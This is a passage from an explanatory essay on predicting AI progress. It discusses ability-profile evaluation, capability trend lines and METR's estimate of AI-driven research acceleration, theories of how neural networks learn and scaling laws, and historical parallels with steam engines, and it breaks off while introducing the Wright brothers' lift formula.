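Another approach predicts performance from the tasks themselves rather than from training. A benchmark average is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed at a particular task. If we know only that a model scores 70% overall, we have to give it a 70% chance on the next question, however easy or hard the question looks. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to make better predictions by describing what each task requires.

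Their method has four steps:

1. They wrote 18 rubrics for different abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial navigation and natural science. A language model reads each task and rates how much it demands of each ability. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the same method to choose small test sets, had GPT-4o rate tasks from 0 to 5.
2. The system under study attempts a large number of rated tasks. The researchers record how its success rate falls as the demand for each ability rises.
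3. The demand level at which it succeeds about half the time is its level for that ability. Together these levels form its ability profile.
4. A separate program, called an assessor, learns from past results to predict success on new tasks from their demand levels. It also considers how hard the answer would be to guess, because a coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no questions right.

Suppose a chatbot has a level of 4 for verbal comprehension and 2 for quantitative reasoning. Summarizing a company's accounts might require a 3 in comprehension and a 0 in quantitative reasoning, so the chatbot will probably succeed. Forecasting the company's cash flow might require a 3 in comprehension and a 4 in quantitative reasoning, so it will probably fail. You could also trace the failure to its quantitative reasoning, which you couldn't do from a benchmark average.

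Zhou and colleagues report that the demand levels predict success well, both on new examples of familiar tasks and on tasks and benchmarks that were not in the assessor's training data. Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks matters more to users, because they keep inventing new ones. The levels also describe the task and the system directly, whereas an IQ score only compares a person with other people.

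The method doesn't need a theory of intelligence, but it does need some ideas about intelligence, since somebody had to choose the 18 rubrics and decide what counts as a 4. It could also fail to predict the odd mistakes that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, such as an image classifier's error on a slightly altered photograph, because the altered version would get the same ratings as the original. And the profile describes a model that already exists. To forecast the next model, a developer would have to extrapolate each of the 18 levels, and the forecast would again depend on the next model resembling the last.

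### How the trends did in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a simple test of extrapolation because it scores models from before and after a large change in how developers train them. Epoch AI fits separate straight lines through the reasoning models and the earlier kind of model, using only those that set a new record when they came out. The line for reasoning models, which begins with OpenAI's o1 models in September 2024, rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier kind.

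The older trend was steady for two years and then stopped being useful for prediction. Extending it to November 2026 would have given a top score of about 146, which OpenAI's o3 had already passed in April 2025.

The newer trend line was much more accurate. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted it to record-setting models up to June. For the second week of November, it predicted a score of 168, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, and Epoch AI's brief of 11 November reported a score of 174. That was 6 points above the trend, or about five months of progress at the earlier pace, and at the very top of the interval. One model in twenty should score above the interval even if nothing has changed, so this score alone is only weak evidence that progress has sped up again. An error of five months would matter little to a company deciding how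 many chips to order.

Better evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes the company's unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

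METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate covers only well-specified tasks with clear answers, and how it relates to messier work is uncertain. METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It tentatively guesses that AI's help with research causes about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

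METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outsiders can therefore partly check the measured speed-up, but must take much of the explanation on trust.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, the news site Decrypt reported in October 2026. Its internal index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview that The News International published on 29 November. The two companies may really differ, or they may be measuring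 progress differently.

### Disputes about the cause

People can agree that a trend changed and still disagree about why. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed another explanation for Anthropic's speed-up in a thread called *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. When the pace of frontier progress doubled in 2024, nearly all of the change came from OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also doubled. Nobody credited AI assistants for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the assistants weren't good enough yet. Anthropic may therefore just have been getting the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

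That would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies, which had already sped up during the baseline period. But unlike nostalgebraist, METR has seen the redacted evidence.

A similar argument concerns an apparent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which METR reported on 24 November. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, replies that the jump lines up with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining during those two years. On this account, it fixed the problem, applied the ideas it had saved up, and used its existing computing power. gw argues that METR should have considered this ordinary explanation as the default, without claiming that it is definitely true.

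The graph so far is compatible with two explanations for why Anthropic's pace doubled, and they imply different futures. If it doubled because of a new training method, we should expect it to stay at the new level until somebody finds another method. If it doubled because AI is doing research, better AI should speed up the research further, and the trend should keep getting steeper.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what the second explanation requires. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report. The argument goes roughly like this:

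1. Capability grows partly because companies use more training compute and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If compute keeps growing as before, then better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they have to arrive 2.5 times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. To make discoveries two to three times as fast, labour has to increase by a factor of four to nine.
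3. Researchers find the easy improvements first. To keep up the faster pace for several months they need still more help, perhaps a factor of ten in total.

Anthropic's employees informally report a factor of about twelve, which fits surprisingly well. Cotra says that if the process compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The reported factor is very uncertain, and people are not good at judging how much faster a tool makes them. But the calculation shows how a causal model, unlike a trend, can connect the speed-up to other quantities, such as staff time and experiment compute, which a company could measure separately to test the explanation.

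### When the tests run out

Extending a trend also requires tasks hard enough to measure new models. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a human professional's time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. To find it, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, which made it hard to say how good the model was. The apparent acceleration of the preceding months could have been real or a statistical artefact. By November METR had acknowledged that measuring these abilities was becoming more difficult (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

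A measure can also keep rising smoothly while becoming a worse guide to what people want to know. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures for research tasks that their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

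The comparison isn't quite fair to METR, because Naam estimates the horizons by converting scores on the Epoch index, and a company's staff may mostly give AI the tasks they find awkward. Even so, small differences in method can't explain factors as large as 33 and 41. Someone who used the benchmark trend to predict when AI could take over a month-long research project would probably be wrong by years, or would at least have no way of knowing whether the prediction was right. More data like OpenAI's and Google's would help, and companies can collect it without a theory.

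### Two readings of the same record

For those who want a theory, the breaks of 2024 and 2025 are what Kosoy warned about when she argued that a trend describes only the range people have measured. The experts didn't see the second one coming either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

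Supporters of measurement can answer that people found both breaks by measuring, while no theory of intelligence predicted either. Once forecasters had found the 2024 break, they could fit a steeper line to the later models, and the line Epoch AI fitted in September 2026 was only about five months of progress short of November's top score. Anthropic also published lower estimates of its own speed-up before METR's report, so the news came in stages.

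How well this answer works depends on how long people can wait to learn that a trend has broken. Epoch AI's detailed report on the 2024 break appeared in April 2026, about nineteen months after the first reasoning models. METR's report came about a year after the break at Anthropic. Most businesses can tolerate such delays, and so can most governments when the stakes are ordinary. But if METR is right, Anthropic's models made about as much progress in the year before the report as they would have made in two years at the old rate. The faster AI improves, the more it will change before anyone has enough data to be sure that the trend has broken.

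A general theory of intelligence might not have given an earlier warning. The 2024 break came from a new training method, and a good theory of learning might have predicted how much it would help. But the explanation METR favours for the later break is mostly about how research gets done. Cotra's model has terms for labour, compute and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, but none for what intelligence is. The causal account that forecasters needed and lacked in 2025 may have been closer to economics than to a theory of intelligence.

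## The case for a theory of how neural networks learn instead

A theory of how neural networks learn would not have to explain intelligence in general. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is starting to emerge, and calls it learning mechanics. It would start from the equations of training and predict how a network's weights, internal activity and performance develop.

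Learning mechanics is less ambitious than a general theory of intelligence because it would cover only neural networks, but it would have to explain the trends that engineers merely fit curves to. Simon and colleagues want accurate predictions of what typically happens, mostly of averages such as the loss, whereas Kosoy seeks guarantees that hold in the worst case.

### Why training might follow simple laws

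Their main reason for optimism is that nothing about training is hidden. A developer chooses the network's architecture, the data, the loss and the learning rule. The simplest learning rule is:

new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the loss)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Researchers can repeat a training run as often as their budget allows and record every weight at every step. In an interview with the AI company Imbue, which supports the research, Simon points out that neuroscientists can write down all the models they want but can measure very little of the brain.

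We can have a system's equations without understanding the system. Ganguli borrows a test from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that we understand a system if we can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. By this test, nobody understands large language models. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights fill 700 gigabytes. To find out what the model would answer, someone given those weights could do no better than run it.

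Roberts, a physicist, still expects simple laws because of what he calls sparsity. A theory is useful only if it contains far fewer adjustable numbers than the experiments it predicts. If 20 particles can interact in groups of any size, a physicist would have to measure about a million interaction strengths, nearly one for every possible experiment. If they interact only in pairs, there are 190 strengths. If they sit in a line and affect only their neighbours, there are 19, and if the strength is the same everywhere, there is one. The laws of physics are like this last case. Roberts expects the data that networks learn from to have structure too, because of the no free lunch theorem, but describing the structure of language could still take far more numbers than describing the structure of light.

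Size can make a system simpler. Ganguli gives the example of why training doesn't get stuck at a high loss. A flat point traps training only if the loss rises in every direction from it. If each direction were equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, this would happen at one flat point in four with two weights, and at about one in 10³⁰ with a hundred. Real directions don't behave this way, but physicists have found that traps far above the lowest loss are exponentially rare in landscapes with many dimensions.

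### A network simple enough to solve

Simon and colleagues give five kinds of evidence for their theory: networks simple enough to solve exactly, limits in which networks become infinitely large, simple empirical laws, rules for choosing training settings, and behaviour that very different networks share.

The best-known exact solution comes from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, who in 2014 studied deep linear networks. These have several layers but leave out nonlinear functions such as ReLU. The smallest example has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by their product, u = ab. It has to learn to multiply by a target strength s, and its loss is ½(s − u)². If the two weights start equal they stay equal, and with very small training steps the product obeys:

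du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Training time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The factor (s − u) is the remaining error. The factor u appears because the effect of changing one weight depends on the size of the other, so while both are tiny neither moves much. Starting from u₀, the solution is:

u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1) × e^(−2st)]

The network gets halfway to its target at time ln(s/u₀ − 1) / 2s. A larger linear network has many such products, one for each pattern in the data. Each product follows its own copy of the equation if the inputs and starting weights are suitable. Suppose a network has to learn a strong pattern with s = 4 and a weak one with s = 1, both starting from 0.001.

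| Training time | Strong pattern (target 4) | Weak pattern (target 1) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The strong pattern reaches half its target at about time 1.04 and the weak one at about 3.45. Each appears after a plateau, and the formula predicts when.

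Fitting a curve to the early data would give much worse predictions. A straight line through the weak pattern's values at times 0 and 1 reaches one half at about time 79. An exponential curve through the same points reaches one half at time 3.1, which is nearly right, but predicts a strength of about 21 at time 5. Someone who watched only the total loss could easily conclude at time 2 that training was almost over, when the network had barely begun to learn the weak pattern.

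Real networks show something similar. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that smooth overall loss curves hide sudden breakthroughs in particular skills, which researchers see only when they split the loss by type of example. The paper also describes how OpenFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, seemed to learn spatial dimensions one at a time, so that its early predictions looked like flattened versions of its final ones. Nobody has worked out whether existing theories could have predicted this.

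The formula works because we knew s. For an ability like writing reliable software, nobody knows what the equivalent of s is, or whether there is just one. Linear networks also can't learn most of what makes real networks useful. Theorists have solved some special cases of nonlinear networks, but Simon and colleagues say no unified framework has emerged.

### Infinite networks and the edge of stability

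Physicists derive the gas law for an infinite number of molecules, and it works well for an ordinary balloon. Theorists similarly treat a neural network's width, the number of neurons in each layer, as infinite. They have found that very wide networks can learn in two different ways, depending on how strongly the network scales its output.

Simon and colleagues illustrate this by repeating an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons was trained to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew a lot and its neurons clustered around the directions of the three neurons they were imitating. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved. Theorists call the first kind of learning rich and the second lazy. A lazy network fits its training data without building new internal features, and typically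 needs more examples.

In 2021 Roberts wrote that infinitely wide networks can't learn features. He recovered feature learning by adding a correction that depends on the ratio of depth to width, which is 0.01 for a network with 50 layers of 5,000 neurons. Simon and colleagues say it is now widely accepted that even infinitely wide networks can learn features if theorists scale the output differently. So anyone applying a result about infinitely wide networks to a real one has to check that the result assumes the right scaling.

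Their best example of an empirical law concerns the sharpness of the loss, which is how strongly it curves in its most curved direction. Suppose the loss along that direction is ½Sx², where S is the sharpness and x is the distance from the minimum. Each training step multiplies x by (1 − ηS), where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a sharpness of 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum but settles towards it. With a sharpness of 250, the factor is −1.5 and the swings grow. The boundary between settling and growing swings is a sharpness of 2/η, which is 200 here.

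In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness typically climbs to about this boundary, 2/η, and then hovers there, rather than staying well below it or causing training to diverge. Halving the learning rate η doubles the plateau. Theorists have since explained that training doesn't diverge because the swings push the weights towards flatter regions. But nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness climbs in realistic networks. The law also holds most cleanly when every step uses the whole dataset, whereas companies use a small random batch.

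### Choosing settings on a small model

The most useful result so far concerns hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. A bad learning rate can ruin an expensive run, and a company can't afford to train its largest model ten times to find a good one. In the Imbue interview, Simon compares the problem to testing a small model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineers know how stress and strain change with size.

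Counting a neuron's inputs helps show how the learning rate should change with a network's width. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up signals from every neuron in the layer below. If that layer is 16 times as wide and every weight changes by the same amount as before, the sum can change by 16 times as much. The learning rate of the hidden layers should therefore fall by a factor of 16 when the width goes from 256 to 4,096. The embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token, doesn't add anything up across the width, so its learning rate should stay the same. These rules are part of a scheme called maximal update parameterisation, or μP.

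Greg Yang and colleagues tested it in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). According to Simon and colleagues, Yang's team trained transformers of different widths on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider under the usual scheme but stayed nearly constant under μP, so a developer could find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Simon says the technique was used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and is now part of how people think about scaling up.

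Newer tests confirm that the method works but cast doubt on the explanation. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) notes that the derivation of μP makes several assumptions that real training violates, such as a fixed amount of data, whereas companies usually train bigger models on more text. In the language models Kalra and Barkeshli studied, μP differs from the usual scheme in four ways, so they tried all 16 combinations. Nearly all of the benefit came from letting the embedding layer learn faster. The usual scheme with this one change did about as well as μP, and μP without it became unstable again.

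Other work has found limits to the transfer:

- *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that the best learning rate carried over to wider models but not to longer runs. Between 5,000 and 20,000 steps, the longer runs favoured smaller rates.
- According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), recent research indicates that the transfer works mainly early in training, unless developers also adjust weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights.
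- *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), which promotes a rival method, reports that a μP network underfitted on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It also warns that settings may not carry over from one dataset to another.

This practical record is still better than that of the formal theories of ideal intelligence. Theorists worked out a rule, and companies save money by using it. But if the rule works for a reason other than the one in its derivation, developers can't rely on the derivation to predict when the rule will fail. And a company that has found the right learning rate still doesn't know what its model will be able to do.

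### Deriving a scaling law

A stronger test of a theory of training would be to calculate how fast the loss falls before anyone has measured it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, try to predict the scaling law's exponent for the amount of training text from the text itself. Their argument has four steps:

1. Tokens that are far apart in a text are more weakly related than tokens that are close together. At a distance of n tokens, the strength of the relation falls roughly as n^−β.
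2. In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any relation weaker than about 1/√P. A model can therefore learn to use earlier tokens only up to a certain distance, which grows as P^(1/2β).
3. The more of the preceding text a model can use, the less uncertain it is about the next token. The uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^−γ.
4. Together these imply that the loss above its floor falls as P^(−γ/2β).

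For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the researchers measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles they measured 0.265 and 0.94, which gives 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the loss of networks the researchers trained from scratch. The exponents imply that halving the part of the loss above the floor would take about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and about 136 times as much for Wikipedia.

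The explanation for this prediction is that more data lets the model use longer stretches of context. The prediction doesn't come entirely from the text, because the only practical way to measure γ was to train networks and see how their loss depended on context. But several different designs gave about the same value, so γ does seem to be a property of the text. The bigger worry is whether the theory holds at larger scales, since the relations these models could learn reached back only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models take in more than 100,000. The theory also applies only when data, rather than model size or computing power, limits performance.

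Liu and Gore (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, makes the exponent about one-third whatever the text. As the predictions get more confident, softmax makes the slope of the loss shrink toward zero, and the way it shrinks determines how training slows down. Different data would change only the coefficients in the scaling law. As evidence, they cite Hoffmann's experiments, where the exponent for data was 0.28 in the original fit and 0.37 in the later one. With an exponent of one-third, eight times as much data would halve the part of the loss that depends on data.

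The evidence doesn't clearly favour either explanation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found scaling laws even in networks trained on data with no power laws in its correlations, which supports Liu and Gore's view that the laws need not come from the text. But the exponents changed steadily as the researchers trained on simpler and simpler versions of language, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed exponent. Both theories could be right under different conditions, since Cagnetta and colleagues study training on a limited supply of text, while Liu and Gore study a single pass through plentiful text. Simon and colleagues say no framework can yet robustly predict the exponents across realistic settings.

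All these calculations depend on facts about data, such as s for the solvable network and β and γ for Cagnetta's formula. Researchers know some properties that many kinds of data share. For example, word frequencies follow Zipf's law, with a few words very common and most rare, and images have structure at many scales. But nobody has a theory of natural data from which to calculate when a model will learn to find security flaws, and Kosoy's programme also lacks one.

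### Whether different networks learn the same thing

Simon and colleagues point to signs that different networks learn in similar ways, which would let a theory of one network apply to others. Image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. In 2024 Huh and colleagues reported that as language models improve, their internal representations (the patterns of activity that inputs produce inside the network) become more like those of vision models, even though language models learn from text and vision models learn from images.

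Whether two representations are alike depends on how you compare them. Suppose two networks each represent a cat, a dog, a car and a truck as points in space. In both, the cat is next to the dog and the car is next to the truck, but the animals are far from the vehicles in one network and close to them in the other. The representations match perfectly if you compare only each point's nearest neighbour, but not if you compare all the distances. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measure matters in practice, citing a 2026 finding by Gröger and colleagues that the apparent convergence depends crucially on it.

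So the claim that all good networks converge on the same representation of the world is premature. A narrower claim might be true, for example that they represent the same things as similar, but to different degrees. That would be useful to a theorist, though it would support fewer predictions about how a new model will behave.

### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues propose three tests of progress towards a science of AI. Researchers should be able to predict a property of a model from its training setup, intervene when a training run is likely to produce an undesirable model, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want.

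Researchers can predict loss best, but they have made some progress on predicting memorisation. The paper introducing Pythia, a set of research models, predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. Its experiments showed no effect of order, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Still, nobody can predict which passages a large model will memorise without training it.

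Researchers have also carried out a few successful interventions. Chen and colleagues noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grammar improves. They changed when the representation appeared and confirmed that it helped cause the improvement.

Design is much further off. Suppose a company wants its image generator to depict each profession with the same proportion of women as in real life. Matching those proportions in the training pictures isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues say that no known training method achieves the goal.

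They add that passing all three tests would not prove that anyone understood training. A developer could predict a property by fitting a curve, or find a good recipe by trying thousands. μP is an awkward case because it helps developers design training runs while theorists still disagree about why it works.

Learning mechanics has its best results on the easiest of these tests, and for quantities such as loss and sharpness rather than skills. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the working parts inside a trained network, to biology. They class the study of a model's capabilities and goals as psychology, which they describe as the farthest of the three from learning mechanics. Predicting what a company's next model can do belongs in this last category.

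### Animals and machines built differently

Learning mechanics would say more about animals if animals learned as networks do, and in one simple case they seem to. *The New Associationism* (2026) points out that the delta rule, a simple way of training a network by correcting its errors, is virtually identical to the Rescorla-Wagner model of Pavlovian conditioning. Suppose a dog hears a bell before every meal, and V is how strongly it expects food. After each meal:

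change in V = k × (food received − V)

If k is 0.2 and each meal counts as 1, V rises from 0 to 0.2 after the first meal, 0.36 after the second and 0.49 after the third, so the dog learns most from the first meal. The network with two weights in a row starts with a plateau because its equation has the extra factor u. Adding a single layer is enough to change the shape of a learning curve. Psychologists could look for both shapes in animals, although an animal's plateau might have many other causes, such as not paying attention.

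Whole brains are much harder to explain than neural networks. Ganguli describes the brain as a set of regions, such as the cortex and the cerebellum, that each have their own learning rules, while developers train a transformer as one uniform system. Nobody can write down the brain's learning rules or record all its connections, so the main reason for optimism about learning mechanics doesn't apply to brains. Roberts thinks working up from microscopic physics to human psychology is "probably too daunting for any entity short of a superintelligence".

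Ganguli is more hopeful. In his programme for a science of intelligence, he wants to use physics to explain how networks learn, take clues from the brain to make AI more efficient, run neural algorithms on quantum hardware, and build digital twins of brains. A digital twin is a network that imitates a piece of brain closely enough for researchers to experiment on it instead. One twin of the retina reproduced the results of two decades of experiments. Researchers used another, of an epileptic brain, to work out signals that then controlled the strength of seizures in the real brain.

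Digital twins avoid the problem of measuring tissue, because researchers can record everything inside them. But a twin is trained to imitate what the tissue does, so a theory of training would explain how the twin learned to copy the retina, not how the retina developed.

Ganguli also wants a science of machine teaching. He notes that no child could learn much from hearing random internet sentences and being told the next word. Adults choose what to teach children and in what order, and children do their own experiments. A theory that takes the training data as given would leave out much of this.

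A theory of how neural networks learn would also not cover some machines, such as the hand-written Deep Blue, which has no training to explain. Cagnetta and colleagues expect their formula to fail even for shallow neural networks, and Liu and Gore's one-third depends on softmax, which a future design might not use. Reinforcement learning is a more pressing gap, because so much recent progress has come from it. Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether solvable models can offer any useful insight into it. In its current form, learning mechanics would probably not have predicted the break of 2024.

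A theory of how neural networks learn would need a theory of data, which is still missing and is the part most likely to apply to other learners. The first layers of many image networks contain edge detectors, and so does the visual cortex, although researchers dispute how far such similarities go. If both have them because edges summarise natural scenes well, the explanation depends on the scenes and would hold for any system that had to learn from them.

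## What the history of science says about theory and engineering

Some earlier technologies ran far ahead of their theory, and people on both sides of the debate about deep learning cite them as precedents. In December 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi told a large machine learning conference that the field had become alchemy, because it relied on tricks that worked but nobody understood. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day that the comparison was insulting and wrong (Synced, 2017).

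LeCun argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that engineers have almost always built things before theorists explained them. They had the telescope before a theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He thinks this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and don't study complex ones until they matter in practice. He also warned that insisting on theory can do harm. Researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, because no theorem guaranteed that training would succeed.

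Nguyen (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, takes nearly the opposite view of the same history in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. Nguyen writes that reliable technology in the traditional sciences typically comes from theoretical understanding, as with spaceflight and semiconductors, and on this account AI is the exception.

### Steam

Thomas Newcomen built his first engine in 1712, James Watt designed his separate condenser in 1765, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Engineers therefore built useful engines for more than a century before they had a theory of them.

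Newcomen's engine filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so the atmosphere pushed the piston down and worked a pump at the other end of a beam. Watt moved the condensing to a separate vessel, so the engine no longer had to reheat the cylinder at every stroke.

These engineers did have some science to work with. Carr (2011), in *Rediscovering Reciprocating Steam*, lists discoveries by seventeenth-century experimenters, including that air has weight and that steam condensing in a closed vessel leaves a vacuum. Anyone who knew this could calculate that the greatest possible force on Newcomen's 21-inch piston was about 5,100 pounds (346 square inches at 14.7 pounds each). VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* quotes a critic who argues against LeCun that such engineering was built on natural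 science. But nobody in 1712 knew how much work a given amount of heat could do.

Engineers made a lot of progress on steam engines without a theory of their efficiency. John Smeaton compared engines by the weight of water they could raise one foot on a bushel of coal. The average for fifteen Newcomen engines was 5.59 million pounds. By studying the effects of cylinder width, stroke and pressure, he built one that raised 9.45 million. A bushel of coal held roughly 700 million foot-pounds of energy, so dividing these figures by 700 million gives the engines' efficiencies. The last two rows of the table use the same energy content, with the coal consumption of ships' engines from Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023).

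| Engine | Date | Share of the coal's energy that became useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Average Newcomen engine | 18th century | 0.8% |
| Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine | 1774 | 1.4% |
| Watt pumping engine | 1792 | 4.7% |
| Typical ocean steamship | before 1866 | about 5% |
| Triple-expansion engine | about 1890 | about 16% |

Carnot, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, complained that people were still trying to improve the steam engine "almost by chance". He wanted to know whether its efficiency had a limit, and whether something other than steam would do better. His argument was short:

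1. An ideal engine produces work as heat passes from a hot furnace to a cold condenser. If you run it backwards, the same amount of work will carry the same heat back to the furnace.
2. Suppose that another engine could get more work out of the same heat.
3. You could use part of its work to run the ideal engine backwards and return all the heat to the furnace.
4. The two engines together would then produce work forever without using any fuel. Carnot took this to be impossible, so no engine can beat the ideal one.

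It follows that the limit depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine uses steam, air or alcohol. Carnot could not calculate it. He didn't even know whether heat produces more work in falling from 100 degrees to 50 or from 50 to zero. The formula came after William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) and Rudolf Clausius reworked the theory around 1850:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

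The temperatures are in kelvins. For steam at the boiling point of water (373 K) and surroundings at 300 K, the limit is 1 − 300/373, or about 20%. Watt's engine had reached about a quarter of that. The comparison is rough because Carr's efficiency figures also include heat lost up the chimney and losses in the pump, which Carnot's limit leaves out.

An engineer could learn from the formula that engines had a lot of room for improvement and that hotter steam was one way to improve them. Steam at 160 pounds per square inch, the pressure in the triple-expansion engines, has a temperature of about 458 K, which raises the limit to about 35%. Carnot had also warned against letting heat flow from hot to cold without doing any work. Watt had said in 1769 that the cylinder should stay as hot as the steam, but according to Technics History, builders insulated their cylinders only when they felt like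 it, because they had no principle to explain why it mattered.

Carnot's theory took a long time to reach engineers. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, Carnot's book got a very favourable review at the French Academy of Sciences in 1824, but the reviewer did not discuss his reasoning. Engineers began to use the theory in the 1850s, when the Glasgow professor Macquorn Rankine explained it to them. John Elder, one of the people around Rankine, built a ship's engine that used the same steam in two cylinders in turn. His *Valparaiso* burned 25% less coal than an equivalent ship with single-cylinder engines.

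Arthur Woolf had built a two-cylinder engine decades before Elder, so Elder's idea of using two cylinders didn't come from theory. After years of trial and error, Woolf's engine was more efficient than Watt's. Woolf's own theory was wrong. He believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch would expand to 20 times its volume before its pressure fell to that of the atmosphere, whereas the ordinary gas law gives about 2.4 times. He therefore made his first cylinder far too small, and when the engine failed he looked for a leak that didn't exist.

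Even the correct theory was a poor guide to which machines would succeed. Rankine recommended hot-air engines because air can get very hot without reaching a dangerous pressure. His physics was right, but air engines never replaced steam engines.

Carnot mistakenly thought heat was a fluid, called caloric, that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones as water runs down to a mill. Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, argues that Carnot's ideal process is also contradictory, since it has to be in perfect balance and yet move. Carnot still got the limit on engine efficiency right, so a theory of intelligence might also give a correct limit before anyone agrees on what intelligence is. But Carnot could measure what went into an engine and what came out, while nobody has agreed on how to measure the output of intelligence.

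### Flight

Wilbur and Orville Wright designed their first gliders with a formula for lift that they had taken from earlier experimenters:

L = k × V² × A × c

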